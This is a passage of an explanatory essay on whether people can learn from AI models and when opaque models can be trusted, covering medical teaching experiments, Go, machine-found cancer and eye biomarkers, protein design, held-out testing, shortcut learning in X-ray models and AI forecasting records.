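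In the last round, people who had seen highlights were right 84.65% of the time, and the others 82.37%. With four images per person, the difference is about one extra correct answer for every 11 people. The paper calls the overall effect of the highlights significant, but the p-value is 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both groups improved significantly from the first test to the last, so the labelled examples taught people something, but the highlights may have added little.

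This experiment also can't show that people learned anything the network had discovered. Spitzer and colleagues used only images that the network classified correctly and whose highlights agreed with the doctors' own markings. A doctor could have made much the same teaching material by hand. The knowledge in this case came from people, though using the network might still save experts' time, which was one of the reasons for the study.

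Other kinds of explanation have also had small effects. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Warren and colleagues taught non-experts to predict blood alcohol content, using an established formula for the correct answers. People who saw counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the result, such as having one fewer drink, were right on 63.6% of new cases. Those who saw causal explanations were right on 61.4%, and a control group was right on 59.0%.

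Some experiments have found no learning. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified wild bees and other species in three sets of ten photographs. They worked alone on the first set, had help from an AI model on the second, and worked alone again on the third. Six groups received different kinds of help, including similar photographs from the model's training data. Participants did not do significantly better on the third set than on the first, and while the model was available they often copied its mistakes.

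### Learning to diagnose lung cancer

The strongest evidence for transfer to beginners comes from two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used an AI system that estimates from a CT scan how likely a lung growth is to be cancer. The system had trained on more than 40,000 cases with diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples, so unlike the network that Spitzer and colleagues used, it learned from something more reliable than doctors' opinions.

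All the trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then diagnosed 30 new scans. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or from three years of follow-up. Some trainees saw the AI system's results in the workshop, some while diagnosing, some in both and some in neither. Full results gave the growth's location, the probability of cancer and measurements such as its volume. For transfer, the important scores are those on scans that trainees diagnosed without help:

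| Experiment | Earlier help from the AI system | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|
| First, 30 scans | None | 67.8% |
| First, 30 scans | Full results in the workshop | 71.0% |
| Second, last 15 scans | None | 77.8% |
| Second, last 15 scans | Location and probability in the workshop | 82.4% |
| Second, last 15 scans | Full results on the first 15 scans | 87.7% |

The researchers randomly assigned trainees to groups, and each kind of earlier help led to a statistically significant improvement. The workshop in the first experiment also made trainees' confidence more realistic. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 10.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for trainees who had no help.

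Accuracy alone doesn't show whether trainees missed more cancers. Those who had AI help only in the workshop made fewer false diagnoses of cancer, but they detected 74.7% of the cancers, compared with about 79% for those who had no help. The difference could be due to chance, but a hospital would want to know whether it is before adopting the method, since missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

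Help on the first 15 scans produced the largest gain, perhaps because trainees could compare the system's answer with their own attempt. He and colleagues argue that these trainees weren't just copying, because they disagreed with the system 75.6% of the time when it was wrong and only 13.8% of the time when it was right. But each diagnosis had only two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer was right. Someone who ignored the system and was right 78% of the time would disagree with 78% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones. The trainees' figures show that they benefited from good advice and that bad advice did them little harm, but not that they could recognise which advice was bad.

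If everyone learns from the same machine, they may also learn to make the same mistakes. Suppose three doctors vote on each scan, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to 79.7% at 71.0% accuracy. Simulated panels of trainees from the AI-assisted workshop were right only 73.3% of the time, a shortfall of 6.4 percentage points. The shortfall was 5.1 points for trainees who had no help, but their panels were less accurate overall, at 70.5%, so the workshop did more good than harm even for groups. Trainees who had help on their first 15 scans had a shortfall of only 2.6 points on the rest. Comparing their own attempts with the system's answers seems to have taught them without making them all think alike.

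These experiments measured learning on a small set of cases over a short time. They can't show whether trainees would still be better at diagnosing cancer a year later, or whether they could teach their colleagues what they had learned.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a longer record. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose its famous move 37 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The programs that followed were stronger still. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, while no person has exceeded 3,900. Under the usual formula for Elo ratings, a human player's chance of winning would be:

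1/(1 + 10^((5,185 − 3,900)/400)) = about 1 in 1,600

Since 2017, players have been able to study with a free program of this kind. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effects on elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professionals' decisions had been fairly stable until the program appeared. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

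Other things changed in professional Go during those years, so the timing doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. In a study by Shin and colleagues, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, showed no significant improvement, while players with access did. This makes a general rise in standards a less likely explanation. However, military service probably affects practice in other ways, and the lack of a significant improvement in a small group doesn't rule out a modest one.

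Go players may have learned general ideas from the programs or memorised particular moves. *Hybrid social learning* describes researchers who replayed human games from the past 300 years and found that professionals' moves had gradually grown closer to those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep increase after 2017. The paper suggests that people copy solutions from AI and keep using them. Copying would explain the closer match whether or not the players understood the moves.

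Shin and colleagues also found that players made more new moves after the programs appeared, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* takes this as a sign that AI enabled players to devise original strategies. That may be right, but a move that is new in human games may be one the player memorised from a program.

Openings make copying especially easy because the same positions recur in many games. A player can memorise a program's recommended replies and play them correctly without knowing what they are for. Later in the game, most positions have never occurred before, so a lasting improvement there would be better evidence that players had learned something general. A good reply to a bad move that no professional or program would normally make would also be better evidence, because the player could not have copied it from the program's lines.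 A player who understood those lines should be able to explain why the move was bad and take advantage of it.

The grandmasters' puzzles could have included a similar test, using pairs of positions that looked almost the same but where AlphaZero's idea worked in only one. Players who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would have used the idea in both. The researchers could also have asked players to predict which small changes to a position would make the idea fail. This would have tested their understanding even more directly, because AlphaZero could have checked their predictions.

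The record of professional Go also doesn't show whether people could preserve this knowledge without the programs, because the programs are still available. Each new player can learn from them directly and correct any errors that teachers have introduced. If each generation of players had to learn only from the one before and retained 90% of what it knew, about 35% would remain after ten generations (0.9¹⁰). People may be able to reconstruct what they have forgotten, but only if they understand why the moves work.

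### When help replaces learning

AI can also prevent people from developing a skill, and a review by He and colleagues covers several studies of this. In one, by Bastani and others, school students used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to mathematics problems, and they did worse once they lost access to it. In another, by Shen and Tamkin, software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with help from AI. They later understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors, particularly if they had let the AI write or correct their code.

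Complete answers seem to do more damage than hints. In a study by Liu and others, people who had used AI for reasoning and reading tasks later performed worse without it and were less willing to persist. The decline was concentrated among those who had asked for direct solutions. A similar problem may affect organisations. Sundaresan and Guler found that clinics improved less with experience when they had adopted software that recommends treatments.

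Most of this evidence concerns people who were still learning, and failing to acquire a skill is different from losing one. To show that AI causes experts to lose skill, researchers would need to measure the experts' unaided performance before and after a period of using AI. They would also need to account for other changes at work, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

The lung cancer trainees are an exception to the pattern because they received complete answers and still learned. He and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scan stayed in front of the trainees, so they could look for what had led to the system's answer, whereas someone who pastes in a finished essay or program may never look at the problem. The trainees also had an incentive to try, since the top 3% won a cash prize. Being able to see the problem can't be enough by itself, because the people identifying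 bees could also see every photograph and did no better once the AI was gone.

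## Can scientists discover new facts by studying a trained model?

The trainees who studied lung scans learned to recognise a disease that doctors could already diagnose. A model trained on outcomes, such as which patients died, might pick up a sign that no doctor has noticed. Before people can know about such a sign, someone has to work out what the model responds to, describe it so that others can recognise it, and test it on new cases.

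### Tumour cells beside fat

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, doctors must decide whether to give chemotherapy. It helps only a small share of patients with stage II cancer and can do serious harm, so doctors want to know which patients are most at risk from the cancer. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a model to predict this risk using microscope slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. They gave it data on how long patients had lived but did not specify what to look for in the slides.

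The model gives each patient a risk score. For every death from the cancer, training tries to increase this fraction:

e^(score of the patient who died) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all patients the study was still following

Suppose the study is following three patients, and the one who dies has a score of 1 while the others have scores of 0. The fraction is 2.72/(2.72 + 1 + 1), or 0.58. Training can increase the fraction by raising the score of the patient who died or lowering the others' scores, so patients who die sooner end up with higher scores.

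In about 70% of pairs of held-out patients where one died of the cancer within five years and the other didn't, the model gave the higher score to the one who died. It did almost as well on 738 patients from later years. Among those with stage II cancer, 86% of the low-risk group had not died of it after five years, compared with 57% of the high-risk group.

The researchers then tried to explain the scores. Signs that doctors already record, such as how deeply the tumour had grown, accounted for only 18% of the variation. So they used a separate network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's slides accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation. Patches in one group had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group. Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, described this group as small clumps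 of abnormal tumour cells next to fat.

The amount of this one feature predicted survival almost as well as the whole model. People could also learn to see it. Three non-pathologists and two pathologists looked at 200 patches, and their answers about the feature matched the computer's grouping 87.0% to 95.5% of the time. But nobody had yet shown that a person's own judgement of the feature could predict survival.

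L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested this in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023). Two pathologists at a hospital in Monza, Italy, studied example pictures and practised on local cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing who had died. They recorded whether the feature was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

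After allowing for cancer stage, patients in whom the feature was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of patients who didn't have it. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.23 to 2.85. Allowing for age, sex and several known signs as well lowered the figure only to 1.79, so the pathologists had learned something that those records didn't contain.

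Smaller amounts of the feature made no visible difference. The death rate was 0.91 times as high when the feature was in one place and 1.00 times as high when it was in several. The planned yes-or-no analysis counted "several places" as having the feature, and its result for deaths from the cancer itself was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Only 36 patients had died of the cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

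The two pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread. Since it usually wasn't, they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. A common measure of agreement, called kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69

L'Imperio and colleagues cite values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer in small vessels, an established sign. Still, both pathologists co-wrote the study, which took place at one hospital and was partly funded by Google. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes the result as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

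### What pathologists had already noticed

The feature was already partly known. Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently found that patients did worse when tumour cells touched fat, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared this sign with the machine's feature in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. All 25 patches most typical of the machine's feature showed direct contact, as did 117 of the 175 patches they examined from the original study. None of the 125 patches without the machine's feature showed it.

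This overlap makes it less likely that either group had found a quirk of its own data. Studies of other models had similar results. The model in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which predicts the cancer's spread, relied most on patches of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, an analysis of more than 4,000 patients, found direct contact more often in tumours that a model had rated high-risk.

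The pathologists' definition may also be the better one. Reitsam and colleagues studied 138 tumours whose cells did not touch fat, and found that 45 of them had cells near it. Those 45 patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93. Contact may therefore matter more than closeness, although a comparison this small could miss a moderate difference.

### Cause or correlate

A sign can predict death without contributing to it. Suppose half of 100 patients with aggressive tumours die, and a tenth of 100 patients with slow tumours die. Touching fat does not change either death rate, but 80 of the aggressive tumours touch fat and only 20 of the slow ones do. Of the 100 patients whose tumours touch fat, 40 + 2 = 42 die. Of the other 100, 10 + 8 = 18 die.

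A doctor could use contact with fat to predict who will die, but a drug that prevented the contact would save nobody. The two claims are different:

contact predicts death: P(death, given contact) > P(death, given no contact)

contact causes death: P(death, if someone produces contact) > P(death, if someone prevents it)

In the example, the first comparison is 42% against 18%. The second is 30% against 30%, because 60 of the 200 patients die whatever anyone does about the contact.

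Researchers could check whether the feature merely reflects a tumour's aggressiveness by comparing aggressive tumours only with other aggressive ones, but only if someone had measured aggressiveness. In Monza, 173 of the 258 patients had no record of a standard molecular test. Wulczyn and colleagues did check whether the model was simply detecting how deeply the tumour had grown, and found that the feature still predicted survival among tumours that had reached the same depth.

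Reitsam and colleagues looked for a mechanism and found that two genes that help cells handle fat, FABP4 and CD36, were more active in tumours with the machine's feature. Patients in whom these genes were very active generally did worse. This would make sense if tumour cells feed on the fat they touch. But it is another correlation, and a tissue sample with more fat cells may show more activity in these genes whatever the tumour is doing.

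Experiments that change the contact or its supposed effect would provide much stronger evidence. Researchers could implant identical tumour cells in mice, block CD36 in a randomly chosen half, and see whether fewer tumours spread in those mice. If blocking it helped only where tumours touched fat, that would support this particular mechanism. A randomised trial in patients could then test whether a drug that blocks CD36 prolongs life. Editing the fat out of a slide and rerunning the model would show only how the model works, as the corrections to the knee X-ray model did.

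Doctors deciding about chemotherapy need different evidence. They can use a sign that causes nothing, as long as patients who have it benefit more from the treatment than patients who don't. Survival rates alone aren't enough to establish this difference in benefit, because high-risk patients may be the ones no treatment helps.

### A person's sex in a photograph of the eye

Doctors had no way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and others reported a network that could, scoring 97% on the same kind of paired comparison as the cancer model. Its answers are easy to check, so the task is a good test of whether people can learn a sign that only a machine has found.

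Researchers first had to confirm that the sign existed. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the 2018 result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained a new model. They used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The model was right 86.5% of the time, and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Some of what it had learned evidently applied only to the UK Biobank photographs, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing.

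Researchers then had to find out what the model was detecting. The fovea, the small area responsible for sharp vision, was important to Korot and colleagues' model, while the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was important to another. Researchers could tell from this which regions to examine, but not which features to look for in them. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared models on photographs centred on different parts of the retina. This locates the information more directly than a saliency map does, because a model can't use a region that isn't in the photograph.

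Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and others have since looked for differences between men's and women's eyes that people can see, and have trained people to see them. Researchers doing this have to guard against chance findings. If they compare the eyes in 40 ways and none of the differences is real, about two will pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If they retest those two on new photographs, the expected number of false findings falls to 0.1. They need a third set of photographs to test the people they have trained.

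A difference between the men and women in a collection may also have nothing to do with sex. If the men are older, for example, a model can score well by detecting age. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a study of eye disease in people with diabetes. They chose 2,967 images so that the male and female groups matched in age, ethnicity and severity of disease, though matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

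### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains short fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on DNA sequences and the positions of methyl groups, which are small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

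Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers investigated what an Alzheimer's classifier relied on. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, all strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. They had expected methyl groups to matter most, because earlier work had linked them to Alzheimer's.

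The researchers turned this into a hypothesis that didn't depend on Pleiades. They trained a logistic regression, the same type of model as the mail filter, on measurements of fragment length alone. They tested it on 25 people from another study:

| What the simple model used | How often it ranked a person with Alzheimer's above one without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 78% | 56% to 95% |
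| Methyl groups | 55% | 29% to 79% |
| Estimates of which cells the DNA came from | 54% | 31% to 78% |
| All three | 84% | 66% to 97% |

Guessing would give 50%, so fragment length probably carries some information. Goodfire concludes that it generalises better than previously reported signs, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to tell. The researchers also chose the model's 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates, keeping those that stood out in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group. This is a sensible precaution, but resampling the same people can't reveal a peculiarity they all share.

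It is unclear whether Alzheimer's changes the length of DNA fragments in the blood. If a clinic left patients' blood standing for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and the DNA broke down while it stood, fragment length would identify the patients without revealing anything about the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that length may only reflect how the data were collected. A larger study could rule this out if staff handled all the samples in the same way and in random order, without knowing which came from patients. If fragment length also changed as the same people became ill, differences between people would be a less likely explanation.

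Studying Pleiades spared the researchers a blind search and led them to a sign they hadn't expected. So far they have only a promising hypothesis, while the pathologists in Monza have a sign they can see for themselves.

### Proteins that work without an explanation

Biologists can also verify a model's output without learning anything from the model. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and models such as AlphaFold predict the shape from the sequence. Nobody can fully explain how they do it, but biologists can check a prediction against the shape of the real protein, which they can find by, for instance, passing X-rays through a crystal of it.

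This check covers one protein at a time. The research institute Biohub released a collection of 1.1 billion predicted structures in May 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Laboratories could never measure more than a tiny fraction of them. Most proteins' functions haven't been established by experiment either. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* reports that under 0.1% of more than 250 million catalogued sequences have a function recorded from an experiment. The institute's system predicts what proteins do and writes out reasons for its predictions. These reasons may help a biologist decide what to test, but they can't replace the test, because a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its answer.

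Protein design reverses the problem, since the model is given a job and proposes a protein to do it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published designs by its general-purpose GPT-6 models, and its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding to all five target proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins that should attach to the targets, and specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates. The article reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though in a separate experiment.

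A success rate of 11% would be terrible for a diagnosis, but it is useful here because the laboratory can discard the failures. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 will bind is:

1 − 0.891²⁰ = 90%

Scores calculated by computer are weaker evidence. In a test of whether protein designs contain a required structure, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model passed, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has made these proteins yet. OpenAI wrote about an earlier protein model that such tests are often of limited value.

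GPT-6 gives reasons for some of its protein designs. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, it first proposed how the designed protein and the receptor might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow this. If the protein binds, that verifies the design but not the reasons, because the protein might attach at a different place from the one proposed. A biologist could check the reasons by replacing the amino acids that supposedly hold the two proteins together. If the reasons are right, binding should weaken, while replacing other amino acids should make little difference. A biologist who could predict the results for new designs would have learned something about binding as well as obtained a useful protein.

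### Where an idea comes from and why to believe it

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it, not because of the daydream. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is the evidence for it.

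In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. If scientists use a model only to generate a hypothesis, then test it by methods that don't rely on the model, the model's opacity does little harm, because they don't need to know how it produced the hypothesis.

The colon cancer work fits this argument well. A reader who distrusts the Graz model, or doubts that the 200 groups of patches describe how it works, can ignore both and look at the results from Monza. The argument doesn't cover a biologist who uses a predicted protein structure as data without measuring it, because the prediction is then the evidence. The argument also depends on an independent test. If the same faulty blood-handling routine affected both Alzheimer's studies, the second would appear to confirm a false result.

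A model can also propose far more ideas than a person can, so more false ones will pass a test by chance. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 suggested signs are real, and that a test detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others. It will pass 8 real signs and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the signs that pass will be real. If those 58 go through an equally good test on new data, about 6 real signs and 2 or 3 false ones will remain. Opacity makes this problem worse because people who understood why a model had suggested a sign could reject some of the bad suggestions before testing them, as doctors did with the asthma rule.

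### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who use AI may come to believe they understand more than they do. These scientists may also think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools.

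Duede's argument doesn't answer this, because testing a hypothesis doesn't uncover the ones nobody proposed. A model trained on slides can suggest only signs that are visible on slides. If a patient's diet or delays in treatment mattered more, scientists couldn't learn that from the model, and a run of successful discoveries from slides might draw money and attention away from studying those factors. The remedy is to keep supporting research that doesn't start with a model. The pathologists in Augsburg did such research and supplied the distinction between touching fat and being near it.

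Scientists can also test themselves for an illusion of understanding by writing down what they expect before they see a result. For example, someone who had learned from the Graz model that tumour cells near fat are dangerous might feel that this explained the deaths. They would probably have predicted clearly shorter lives for the 45 patients whose tumours came close to fat without touching it, but the data did not show this.

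## Is it reasonable to rely on a model that nobody understands?

Scientists who can test each of a model's suggestions don't need to know how the model arrived at them. But when a hospital uses a model to read chest X-rays, doctors must choose a treatment before anyone knows whether the model was right. They need evidence of how reliable the model's answers are in general, which most often comes from a held-out test.

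### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases. The share of all such cases it would get right, its true accuracy, may not be 90%, because the 1,000 cases could happen to be easy or hard. An inequality named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how misleading they are likely to be. For n test cases and any margin t:

P(measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

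With 1,000 cases, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t is 0.043, so a test of this size has at most a 5% chance of being wrong by more than 4.3 percentage points. For the mail filter that got 190 of 200 messages right, the margin is 9.6 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

Nothing in the formula describes the model. It holds for two parameters or 200 billion, so a held-out test can seem to make understanding unnecessary. But the guarantee rests on several assumptions:

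1. The test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will meet in use.
2. The test cases are independent. If 1,000 X-rays come from 100 patients, and the model gets all of a patient's X-rays right or all of them wrong, there are really only 100 cases and the margin is 13.6 points.
3. Nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model.
4. The labels are correct and record what matters.

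Developers can easily break the third assumption by accident. If a team tries 100 models on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, there are 100 chances for a model to score well by luck, and the margin grows to 6.4 points. Training chooses among vastly more models, one for every possible setting of the parameters, so a large network's accuracy on its own training examples guarantees almost nothing about its accuracy on new cases.

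Strictly speaking, a team can use a test set only once. Scorzato (2024) adds in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that even reading about other people's results on a popular dataset can influence how a researcher designs the next network, and the dataset is then no longer a clean test.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The first assumption is the hardest to secure. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured how often it ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, where guessing would give 50%:

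| New X-rays from | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 93.1% |
| Mount Sinai only | 80.5% |
| NIH only | 73.3% |
| Hospitals in Indiana | 81.5% |

The mixed score is much higher than the score for either hospital alone because the hospital is itself a clue. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule could ignore the lungs and always rank a Mount Sinai X-ray above an NIH one. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so the rule would correctly rank 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. The total is about 86%, and Zech and colleagues measured 86.1% when they tested this rule.

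A network can easily learn to do this. The researchers trained one to recognise which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. They then trained and tested networks on several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The groups differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

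Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the watermark on the horse pictures was another example. In Zech and colleagues' study, scores fell significantly in three of five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The other two comparisons are weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because the Indiana collection contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. With so few cases, an estimate of the share of pneumonia cases a model detects would have a margin of error of about 22 points by Hoeffding's formula.

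Later studies found similar drops. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for reading lung scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. Performance can also drop within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It ranked 76% of pairs correctly on its original dataset and 67% on a second dataset, which covered a longer and partly later period at the same institution.

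Distribution shift, a change in the kind of cases a model is given, can happen without any shortcut. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) gives the example of early COVID-19 symptoms that became less useful for diagnosis as the virus mutated. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a network that replaced part of a climate model. The network was very accurate on test cases but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 °C warmer than in its training data, which is a serious fault in a tool for studying a warming climate.

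Developers can remove a shortcut once they know about it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a model to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and it then did better at other hospitals. A hospital that doesn't know what a model relies on can still test it on 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays of its own. Hoeffding's guarantee then applies to that hospital until its patients or equipment change.

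### Judging by track record

Forecasting contests offer a test that no developer can contaminate, since nobody knows the answers when the forecasters submit their predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has been comparing AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters since 2024. When a predicted event happens, the score for that question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

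A negative average means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots averaged −20.03, which is like giving a probability of about 65% to events that the professionals put at 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the latest season, which is like giving 79.8% instead of 80%.

The remaining gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. Together, the gap and the p-value imply a margin of about 6 points in either direction. Either team could still be moderately better, though a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. The record led de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, to withdraw a judgement from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters,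 but the scores are public.

A model's good forecasting record may partly reflect other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But for some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the human experts, had clearly beaten that price. A model that just repeated the price would have an excellent record but be useless on any question without a market. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to guard against one kind of copying.

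A track record also covers only certain kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to others, such as how a party's election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If that party loses, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects that contests made up of short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. The point is sound, although the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter.

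Rare mistakes are a further difficulty. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in a share p of its uses, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 uses is:

(1 − p)^1,000

A model that makes a dangerous mistake about once in every 330 uses still has a 5% chance of making none in 1,000 uses, so a model with no mistakes in 1,000 uses could have an error rate that high. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million uses without a mistake. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the model with a new version that had no record of its own.

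### Whether reliability is enough

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. Large networks seem to be essentially opaque, since a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to work through a single prediction by a model with 100 billion parameters.

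According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys also worried that people often have no method for working out what a network's activations represent. Humphreys concluded that computers are pushing people away from the centre of science. Ratti replies that scientists still control other important parts of the work. *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* (Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) adds that people still have to create and test the models and interpret their outputs.

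These replies concern people's role in science and don't make the network any easier to understand. But it can still be reasonable to rely on a network that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because they had seen it work in many patients like their own.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek built a theory on this idea in 2018, called computational reliabilism. Like Bai's argument for machine knowledge, it holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow the process. They wrote about computer simulations, and other philosophers have since applied the theory to machine learning. It lists four signs that a system is reliable:

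- It passes formal checks and tests of accuracy.
- Its results hold up when conditions vary.
- It has a history of successful use.
- Relevant experts judge it sound.

The pneumonia network would have passed the first check with a score of 93.1%. The second would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought to try another hospital. The list is sensible practical advice, but Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the theory does not settle how to combine the four signs or which cases a model is reliable for. For example, the network's task could be described as "reading X-rays from these two hospitals" or "reading X-rays", and it is much more reliable at the first.

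Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Buijsman that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the present ones, as long as the range of circumstances is wide enough that a right answer isn't an accident. This would work well for the climate network, since anyone can check whether the sea is warmer than in the training data. It is harder to apply to X-rays, because a doctor might find the Indiana pictures very similar to the others, but nobody knows which similarities affect the network's output.

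Grote and colleagues also object that the last two signs presuppose settled standards for using a model, which machine learning has unsettled. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate of risk. Experts' approval can also be circular. If radiologists trust a model only because of its test score, their trust adds no evidence beyond the score.

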